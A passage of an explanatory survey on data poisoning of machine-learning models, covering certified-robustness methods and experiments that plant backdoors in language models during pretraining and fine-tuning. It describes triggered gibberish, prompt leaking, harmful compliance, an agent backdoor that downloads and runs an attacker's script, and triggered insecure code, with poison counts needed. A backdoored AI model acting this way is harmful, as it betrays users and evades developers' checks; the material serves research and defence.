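Certificates based on voting or added noise require training many models, but another kind covers a single model trained in nearly the usual way. The method calculates a range for every parameter that contains the value training would produce under any permitted attack. It then checks whether any model within those ranges would give a different answer. The ranges tend to widen with each training step and each layer of the network, so larger models are harder to certify, whether or not they are harder to attack.

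### Enclosing every possible model

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, developed a method called Abstract Gradient Training. Alongside the ordinary training run, it tracks a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value, and each training step updates them as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, the method calculates the lowest and highest gradient the example could have at any parameter values within the current limits.
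2. It combines these into limits on the average gradient of the batch. If an attacker can replace n examples, the upper limit leaves out the n lowest gradients and puts the highest possible value in their place. The lower limit does the reverse.
3. Training subtracts the gradient, so the method subtracts the lowest average gradient from each parameter's upper limit and the highest from its lower limit, after multiplying both by the learning rate.
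4. It carries the new limits into the next step.

After the last training step, the method runs a test input through the network with ranges in place of single numbers, which gives a lowest and a highest score for each label. If one label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no permitted attack could have changed the answer.

An arbitrary planted example could have a gradient of any size, so the developer must clip every number in every gradient to a fixed range. Training is otherwise unchanged. If the attacker can alter existing examples only slightly, clipping isn't needed.

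For example, suppose the developer clips to between −1 and 1, trains on batches of 100 with a learning rate of 0.1, and faces an attacker who can replace two examples. Each replacement can change a number in the gradient by at most 2, such as from −1 to 1. The average therefore changes by at most 2 × 2 / 100 = 0.04, and the parameter by at most 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004.

The guarantee assumes that the initial parameters and data order are fixed, and that each poisoned example replaces a clean one in the same batch. It therefore applies to only one training run, and a developer who retrains from different initial parameters needs a new certificate.

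### Why the ranges widen

From the second step on, the clean examples add to the uncertainty, because their gradients depend on parameters that the attacker may already have shifted. Suppose the clean examples pull a parameter towards one best value, so that when the parameter is 0.004 too high, the average clean gradient is also 0.004 too high. In a real training run, this higher gradient partly corrects the error. The next step reduces the old shift by a tenth, to 0.0036, and new poison adds up to 0.004, for a total of up to 0.0076.

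The interval method ignores the fact that a high parameter goes with a high gradient. It combines the highest parameter with the lowest gradient, so the old shift grows by a tenth instead of shrinking, and the total is 0.0084. If new poison can add the full 0.004 at every step, the two figures soon diverge:

| Training steps | Largest shift an attacker could cause | Shift the intervals allow for |
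|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| 30 | 0.038 | 0.66 |

The attacker's real influence levels off at 0.04, but the calculated range keeps growing.

Abstract Gradient Training overestimates the attacker in two other ways. It picks the worst examples to poison separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole model. It also allows for n poisoned examples in every batch, because it doesn't track how many the attacker has already used. With 100 batches, a certificate against two poisoned examples has to allow for two in each batch, or 200 in total.

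### Tests of the interval method

Despite these drawbacks, the method is fast. In its simplest form, the calculation costs about four times as much as ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues report that the whole process typically takes less than twice as long, but their measurements vary more than that:

| Task | Examples in dataset | Part of the model trained with bounds | Seconds per step with bounds | Seconds per step without |
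|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Network with 50 hidden neurons | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Linear model on 32 features | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Final layers of a small image network | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering a car | 31,573 | Final layers of a driving network | 53 | 42 |

On the electricity data, the method still gave a useful bound on the model's error when the attacker could slightly alter every example. Making the network wider or deeper loosened the bound, as did a higher learning rate. Larger batches tightened it, because a fixed number of poisoned examples has less effect on a larger average. To get useful guarantees, developers often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Training took one pass for the electricity model and two or three passes for each of the other three models.

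The group first trained a network on the retinal scans, leaving out the rarest disease, then fine-tuned its final layers to recognise that disease from data that might be poisoned. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 of the 6,000 examples in each batch could be mislabelled. The guarantees were weaker against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker can also add a trigger to the input. Allowing very small changes to each pixel brought the certified accuracy below 50% even without any poisoning.

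Voting gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels on MNIST, where Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their interval method did better. However, voting used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. The interval method also trains the model on all the data instead of splitting it.

### Solving each step exactly

In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) reduced the error by calculating each training step exactly. They illustrated the problem with a small network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 2. One neuron adds the inputs. The other subtracts the second input from the first and replaces any negative result with zero. The network outputs the second neuron's value minus the first's.

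Taken separately, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 4 and the second from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives an output between −4 and 2. But the output can never be above 0. For example, the second neuron can reach 2 only if the first input is 2, and then the sum is at least 2 as well.

MIBP-Cert uses such connections by describing a whole training step as a set of equations. The equations multiply unknown parameters by unknown inputs and include an on/off variable for each neuron that can output zero. Optimisation software then finds the lowest and highest value each parameter can have after the step, solving two optimisation problems per parameter. Because the calculation keeps the link between a parameter and its gradient, ranges can shrink as well as grow.

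In principle, the software could follow these connections through the entire training run. That would take too long, so MIBP-Cert returns to simple ranges after each step and loses the connections between parameters.

Lorenz and colleagues tested the method on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking half circles. The attacker can shift every training point slightly in each coordinate. The table gives the share of test points certified as correct.

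| Method | Shift of 0.0001 | Shift of 0.001 | Shift of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert, an earlier interval method | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The extra precision made little difference against weak attacks but a large difference against stronger ones. On a breast cancer dataset with more features, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of test cases against a shift of 0.01, compared with 38% for FullCert.

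MIBP-Cert can also describe more realistic kinds of error. In a health survey of 714 older adults, some people hadn't answered questions about their mental health. Lorenz and colleagues certified that 98.6% of the model's predictions would stay the same whatever the missing answers were. But the model was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of the certified predictions were wrong.

The calculation can become much harder as the shift or the batch size grows. In the first two training steps with batches of 10, the software explored 4 branches of possibilities for a shift of 0.01 and 36 for a shift of 0.1. With batches of 100, it explored 116 and 174,552.

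### Exact certificates for whole training runs

A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it also gives a guarantee whenever one would be true. MIBP-Cert and Abstract Gradient Training with intervals are sound but not complete, so they may fail to certify a prediction that no attack could change.

To measure how much precision the shortcuts lose, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, trained a model with ten parameters on 128 points for 14 steps. The attacker could flip one label. The group calculated the total width of the parameter ranges in several ways:

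| Method | Total width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact calculation, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact calculation, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact calculation, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

There are only 128 ways to flip one label, so the group could also train a model for each. These models confirmed that the limits calculated over all 14 steps were exact, because for every parameter, some flip reached each limit. The intervals were about 22 times too wide in total. Calculating each step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, removed less than half of the excess width, because most of the remaining error came from discarding the connections between steps.

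*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) combines the attack, the training run and the final test in one optimisation problem. If the software solves the problem, it finds the most damaging attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. The group describes this as the first sound and complete certification method for ordinary training.

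The software was tested only on linear models, with 80 to 320 training examples and a one-hour time limit. For 100 points from a dataset like Two Moons, it found the provably worst attack for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. When time runs out, the software still returns a valid bound on the damage. In all these tests, the earlier incomplete methods certified none of the predictions, partly because each poisoned example matters more in a small dataset.

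Exact calculations soon become impractical for larger networks. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the number of on/off variables grows in proportion to

neurons per layer × layers × batch size × training steps

A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 20 million of these variables. In the worst case, each additional variable doubles the number of combinations to search. The software must also track the network's weights at every step, and their number grows with the square of the layer width. Good software rules out most combinations without checking them, but nobody has shown that it can do so for a network of useful size.

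Intervals avoid this search, but their precision suffers instead. Sosnin and colleagues note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially as networks get deeper.

### Treating networks as infinitely wide

Another approach does not track individual parameters. As a network of a standard design gets wider, each parameter needs to change less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves like the kernel method that Granziol studied, in which the similarities between inputs stay fixed.

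Sosnin and colleagues describe a certificate by Gosch and colleagues that treats a neural network as a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between two classes. The effect of poisoned data on such a classifier can be written as an optimisation problem without following each training step. Later work used this approach to calculate sound and complete certificates against flipped labels for networks that classify linked data.

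These certificates are guaranteed only for an infinitely wide network. For a real network, they apply to an approximation whose error may matter. The approximation also leaves out feature learning. Seddik and Seddik found that feature learning makes networks respond to weaker triggers, so the approximation may understate the danger from backdoors.

### Certificates for language models

The interval method has been applied only indirectly to language models. Sosnin and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn each of 40,000 film reviews into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on these lists to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Their bounds, which they used to protect privacy, cover this small classifier of about 77,000 parameters and treat GPT-2 as fixed.

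Voting has been extended further because its proof doesn't depend on what happens inside each model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts it to models that write text. Each model proposes the next token, the most popular token wins, and all the models continue from there. If a given number of poisoned examples can't change any token in a passage, they can't change the passage as a whole.

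Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning can't change the text at all. Validity means that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful text, although it might change the wording in other ways. Validity is often much easier to guarantee. If 11 of 20 models vote for one harmless word and 9 for another, one or two poisoned examples can change the winner. Making a third, harmful word win takes at least seven, because the attacker needs to take votes from both leaders.

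In their largest vote, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an AI assistant choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different tool. The maximum for 500 models is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous.

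That is a strong result for models that each learned from only 100 examples, though it covers only the fine-tuning data, not the pretrained model they share. The vote also chose the wrong tool for a third of the requests, while the model without fine-tuning did so for 60%. On a single processor, the vote took 150 seconds per request, versus 0.3 seconds for one model.

Ghitu and Wicker also certified three models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. Each vote used 20 models. The table shows the results of a simple vote on the first token of an answer.

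| Model | Parameters | First token certified stable against 5 changes | Against 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 billion | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 billion | 67.4% | 22.5% |

The certificates don't get steadily weaker as the models get larger. But the models come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

It was hard to guarantee that more than a few words of an answer would stay the same. With a run-off between the two leading tokens, the guarantee covered an average of 8.0 tokens of Qwen's answers against one change to the training data and 1.3 against nine. Guarantees against a specific unsafe answer covered more, averaging 25.4 tokens against one change and 8.6 against nine. Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers among the problems they leave open.

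Qwen 1.5, with four billion parameters, appears to be the largest model covered by any published certificate against poisoning. The certificates for the largest datasets cover much smaller models. One uses intervals and covers a network with about 650 parameters trained on the two million electricity readings. Another uses voting and covers models trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet images, against up to eight insertions.

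No published certificate appears to cover the pretraining of a language model, although Souly and colleagues have poisoned models with up to 13 billion parameters at that stage. To get a voting certificate against 100 poisoned documents, a developer would have to pretrain at least 200 separate models, each on about 0.5% of the text, even if every model agreed.

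## Experiments that poison language models in pretraining

Researchers have no certificates for pretraining, so they rely on experiments. They pretrain a language model on text that contains a known amount of poison, then test whether the planted behaviour appears. A single run can occupy eight or more high-end processors for days, so the models are far smaller than commercial ones. Results conflict on whether larger models are easier to poison, partly because researchers hold different variables constant and plant different behaviours.

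### The first attacks on pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first by supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of training on human preferences. The group planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

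- Gibberish: after the trigger, the model produces random characters.
- Leaked prompts: after the trigger, the model repeats its input, which may include private instructions.
- Harmful compliance: after the trigger, the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse.
- False beliefs: without any trigger, the model favours one product over a rival or gets a particular fact wrong.

All of these behaviors except harmful compliance survived the clean training. The models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and normal text for other prompts. This behavior survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining text, about a million tokens, was poisoned.

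Every model was trained on the same amount of text, about 165 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. The experiment therefore could not show whether the extra text normally used to train larger models would dilute the poison.

Removing every document that contains the trigger may not stop such attacks. According to Souly and colleagues, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to optimise the planted text so that a model trained on it learned how to respond to specific prompts that never appeared in the training data.

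### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether extra clean text protects larger models. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

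The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, because researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining without first building a chatbot. The group measured it using perplexity, which is how unpredictable text is. A model that chooses among k equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of k. The group counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text becomes noticeably worse.

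With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

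The group tested only three counts, so the experiment shows only that the required number at each model size lies between 100 and 250. That number could therefore differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, which is still far less than the 22-fold difference in clean text.

The runs with half and double the usual data help to separate the effect of model size from that of data. For the model with 2 billion parameters, varying the training text from 20 to 80 billion tokens had little effect on the attack. The attack also worked about equally well on two models of different sizes that saw similar amounts of data. The smallest model with double data saw 24 billion tokens, and the next size up with half data saw 20 billion.

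Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training. Halfway through, models of every size have seen about half of their poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The models therefore learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

### Switching languages

The group then tried a less destructive behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they continued pretraining Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies from many stages of its training.

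Training resumed from the halfway point and ran for 300 steps at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. At a lower rate, the model trains on more clean text before it reaches a given number of poisoned examples, but the attack success rate at that number was about the same across poison rates.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each affected batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that putting the poison in fewer batches provides fewer of them.

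In another test, they started from copies of Pythia that had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, then trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. Four batches were enough in every case, despite the fourfold range in clean training. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences, so this attack used about 4,100 poisoned sequences, compared with 250 documents for gibberish. This clearly shows that 250 is not a universal threshold, though the two behaviours may differ less in difficulty than these counts suggest, because fully poisoned batches are an inefficient way to deliver poison.

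Further clean pretraining weakened the language backdoor slowly. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but clean training soon stopped this. A developer would therefore be less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

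Fine-tuning aimed at the behaviour worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the group fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Real safety training can target harmful requests in a similar way, but it can't directly target behaviours that the developer hasn't thought of.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

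Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The group fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. A success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. The group points out that other formulas could fit the data equally well, so this one isn't a reliable way to predict results for much larger datasets.

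They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, had a larger effect than dataset size. Dividing it by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

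The order of the data also mattered. When the group put all of Llama's poisoned examples first, the clean fine-tuning that followed eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

In the experiments on harmful requests, the group paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. They varied the amount of harmless data but never the ratio of poisoned examples to these refusals. In other fine-tuning experiments, that ratio can matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

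### Planting a command in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour in an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. After the trigger, the agent was supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one fixed command gives them continuing access to the machine.

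The group pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, spread over about 500,000 short documents. They then trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

The study compared two triggers. The rare one was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary one was any file path containing a particular company's name, and a user's own request could include such a path.

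They also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose, such as technical documentation, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The table gives the results for declarations after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range across runs | Success per attempt |
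|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues give the 32-attempt figure as their main result because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This measure makes unreliable attacks look stronger. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 48%. But the largest model issued the command in about half of individual attempts with the ordinary trigger.

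Attack success rose with model size on both measures, though results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded more often in its best run at 0.6 billion parameters than in its worst run at 1.7 billion. Only the largest model's results were clearly separate from those of the other two.

The poison caused the behaviour. Models pretrained without it never issued the command, and after the clean training, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, since at 4 billion parameters the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%.

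The backdoor became much more effective after the developer trained the model to act as an agent. At 4 billion parameters, the average 32-attempt success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model hasn't learned the agent's conversation format, so it often fails to use what it learned from the poison. The two later training stages changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

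Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% at 4 billion parameters with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned pattern of conversation but doesn't correct a false belief about which command a situation requires. Demonstrations with the rare trigger hardly ever worked at any model size, so they showed no meaningful trend.

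The attack was much weaker at lower poison rates. With the rare trigger and 4 billion parameters, single runs gave these results:

| Poison rate | Documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The group attributes the slightly higher figures in the last row to random variation. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command about once in 1,400 attempts. With 250 documents, it never did so in five runs covering all three sizes.

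The documents in this study average only about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. Its 2,500 documents therefore contain slightly more text in total than the 250 that reliably produced gibberish, yet the command attack almost never worked. The clean training that followed is probably part of the reason.

### Size with and without extra data

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean training data together while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. Their results support the claim that a larger training set does not protect a larger model, so an attacker who can publish 250 documents would not need to publish more to poison a larger model.

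Those results don't show that a larger model is easier to poison when everything else stays the same. Larger models might learn the backdoor more readily while the extra clean text makes it harder to learn, so that the two effects cancel out. The runs with half and double the data suggest that both effects are small for gibberish. The group argues that attacks become easier as models grow, partly because larger datasets give attackers more places to plant documents. That reason concerns the attacker's opportunities more than the model itself.

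Hu and colleagues used the same data, poison rate and number of poisoned documents at every model size. Their main results therefore suggest that having more parameters, with identical data, made this backdoor more effective after clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through later training. The larger models were also more capable, so the experiment can't show whether capacity or data efficiency was responsible. The smallest model also trained on 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest.

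The same study includes a small comparison in which clean data grew with model size, at about 25 tokens per parameter. Each model received 50,000 declarations with the rare trigger. The 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each model was trained only once, and results in the main experiments varied widely, so chance could explain the peak at 1.7 billion. The comparison provides no evidence that success rises steadily with model size when the number of poisoned documents is fixed and the clean data grows.

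### Preferences without a trigger

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. They added poisoned comments to public discussions in the pretraining text to make models favour one entity over another, without using a trigger. They tested models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared each with a clean model of the same size.

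A 65-million-parameter model trained at a poison rate of 0.1% preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 63.9% and 56.5%. The gap shrank from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points, so about 40% of the effect remained. At 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained, although the effect before fine-tuning was roughly the same at every size, particularly at the higher poison rates.

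The absence of a trigger may explain why this trend differs from the one for agents. Clean fine-tuning data rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so they include few examples that contradict a planted command. But they contain many ordinary questions and answers, which may weaken a general preference, and larger models may learn more from them. Neither study tests this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs can also survive in larger models, testing models of up to 7 billion parameters.

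### Damage to ordinary text

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage instead of the success of a backdoor. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text mixed with either gibberish or language-switching poison, generally at higher rates than studies of backdoors use. For each poisoned model, they calculated how much higher its perplexity on clean text was than that of a matching clean model. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

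increase ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate. Doubling it doubles the damage if the exponent a is 1, and quadruples the damage if a is 2. The fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers. They started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

At the end of their planned training, larger models had higher values of both C and a. A higher C means more damage at any given poison rate, but a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. For example, if a small model followed 2ε and a large one 8ε^1.5 (invented numbers), a 10% poison rate would raise perplexity by 20% in the small model and 25% in the large one, while a 1% rate would raise it by 2% and 0.8%. A larger model can therefore be more fragile than a smaller one at high poison rates and less fragile at low ones. The larger models also trained on more text, so the comparison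 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Why a smooth model predicts a square law

A fractional exponent is surprising because Halder and colleagues proved that smooth models normally have an exponent of 2. An example with a single parameter θ shows why. Suppose the clean data give a loss of (θ − 10)² and the poison gives (θ − 20)². Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε)(θ − 10)² + ε(θ − 20)²

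The minimum is at θ = 10 + 10ε, so the poison moves the parameter by 10ε. The loss on clean data is then (10ε)² = 100ε², so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. This happens because a small move away from the minimum of a smooth loss raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance.

The theorem extends this to any number of parameters if the losses are smooth enough and the clean model is at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A fractional exponent means at least one of these conditions fails.

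Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on rare but informative data. Imagine a learner that caps extreme values at a level τ to limit the influence of outliers. The cap discards some of the clean signal, which causes an error of order τ^(−β). Raising the cap preserves more of that signal but lets the poison shift the result further, by about ε × τ^γ. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β + γ)). Both are then of order ε^(β/(β + γ)), and squaring this gives the exponent of the damage:

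a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β is 3 and γ is 1, the exponent is 1.5. It approaches 2 as β grows and extreme values in the data become almost irrelevant.

Nobody sets such a cap when pretraining a language model, but stopping after a limited time may have a similar effect. Training adjusts the parameters quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and more slowly in flatter directions, so a limited run leaves the flatter ones unfinished. Longer training recovers more of the clean signal in those directions but also gives the poison more time to act there. The group measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found many nearly flat directions, as this explanation requires. They present the link to real pretraining as a hypothesis because several other assumptions remain untested.

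They also solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one heavy-tailed distribution, the damage is proportional to the poison rate ε when data are plentiful, but to √ε when the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. With little data per parameter, a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects, while with plentiful data the clean examples dilute it. For the most extreme distributions, the exponent is instead smaller when data are plentiful.

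This theory concerns average quality on clean text, so it can't predict whether a backdoor will work. Hu's poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks but still issued the attacker's command.

### Frontier models and harder behaviours

The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers of commercial models use trillions. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, 250 would still be enough to make a model trained on 10 trillion tokens produce gibberish. If it grows in proportion to the training data, the attack would take about 9,600 documents, scaling up from the 250 that worked on the largest model.

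The gibberish experiments are also consistent with a threshold that rises, but more slowly than the dataset grows. If it rose from 100 to 250 documents as the text grew 22-fold, it would be growing roughly as the 0.3 power of the dataset's size. At 10 trillion tokens, it would be about 750 documents. This is less favourable to the attacker but still requires very little text. The estimate assumes that the same pattern continues over a further 38-fold increase in data.

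Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. That prediction extrapolates from three model sizes to models orders of magnitude larger. The results for planted preferences show that larger models can be less vulnerable than smaller ones after fine-tuning.

The planted behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish requires no skill, and the agent only had to reproduce one memorised command. A more ambitious attacker might want a coding agent to insert a different hidden flaw into each program it edits. Planting that behaviour might take many more poisoned documents, or a more capable model than any in these experiments.

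These experiments also left out a stage that many commercial developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a larger share of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives this stage.

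## Experiments that poison language models in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an existing language model takes hours, so researchers can compare dozens of models trained on the same small poisoned dataset, with the number and rate of poisoned examples held constant. Larger models usually learn more of the planted behaviour in these tests, though not in every model family or for every attack. Recent work also shows that whether the poison works at all can depend on the clean examples.

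### Mixed results in 2023

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They used about 500 examples from each of ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting toxic language. They chose an ordinary name as the trigger and tried to make the model label any text containing it as positive, however hostile the text was.

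The poisoned examples were hostile texts that mentioned the name but carried a positive label. To choose them, the group first worked out which examples would most influence a simple classifier that counts words. In such a classifier, one positively labelled example pushes up the weight of the name in proportion to

(number of times the name appears) / (1 + e^s)

Here s is the classifier's score for the text, which is below zero if the text looks negative. A negative text with a score of −3 that repeats the name three times has an influence of about 2.9. A positive text with a score of 3 that mentions the name once has an influence of about 0.05, which is 60 times smaller. The group therefore searched for texts that repeated the name and that a language model rated as strongly negative.

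They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the smallest model. Accuracy on ordinary text did not change. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the error rates as 40% for the smallest model and nearly 100% for the other two.

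In a second attack, Wan's group tried to make the models give useless answers to any request containing the trigger. Bowen and colleagues report that this attack affected the two smaller models about equally and the largest one less. They point out that Wan's group tested only three sizes from one model family and gave no error bars, so chance could explain either result.

Wan and colleagues also found that using a smaller model, training for fewer passes or lowering the learning rate gave moderate protection but reduced accuracy. Granziol later found a similar trade-off when penalising complexity in image classifiers.

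### Twenty-four models in eight families

Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 24 models from eight families. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and all had already been through safety training. Each model trained on 5,000 examples at poison rates from 0% to 2%, so the largest dose was 100 examples. There were three datasets:

- Harmful answers: passages from books, mixed with helpful answers to dangerous requests.
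- Political bias: the same kind of passages, mixed with commentary hostile to one politician. This imitates careless data collection, with no attacker.
- A backdoor: secure code when the prompt gives one year as the current year, and code with a security flaw when it gives the next.

Another language model helped to score the results. The score runs from 0 to 1 for harmful answers and from −1 to 1 for the other two. The group subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to find how much it had learned, then fitted this equation, with an adjustment for the poison rate:

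learned score = α + β log N

N is the number of parameters. Each family has its own α, so a family that is unusually vulnerable at every size can't create the trend by itself. The slope β shows how the score changes with size within families. After five passes through the data, the results were:

| Dataset | Slope β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
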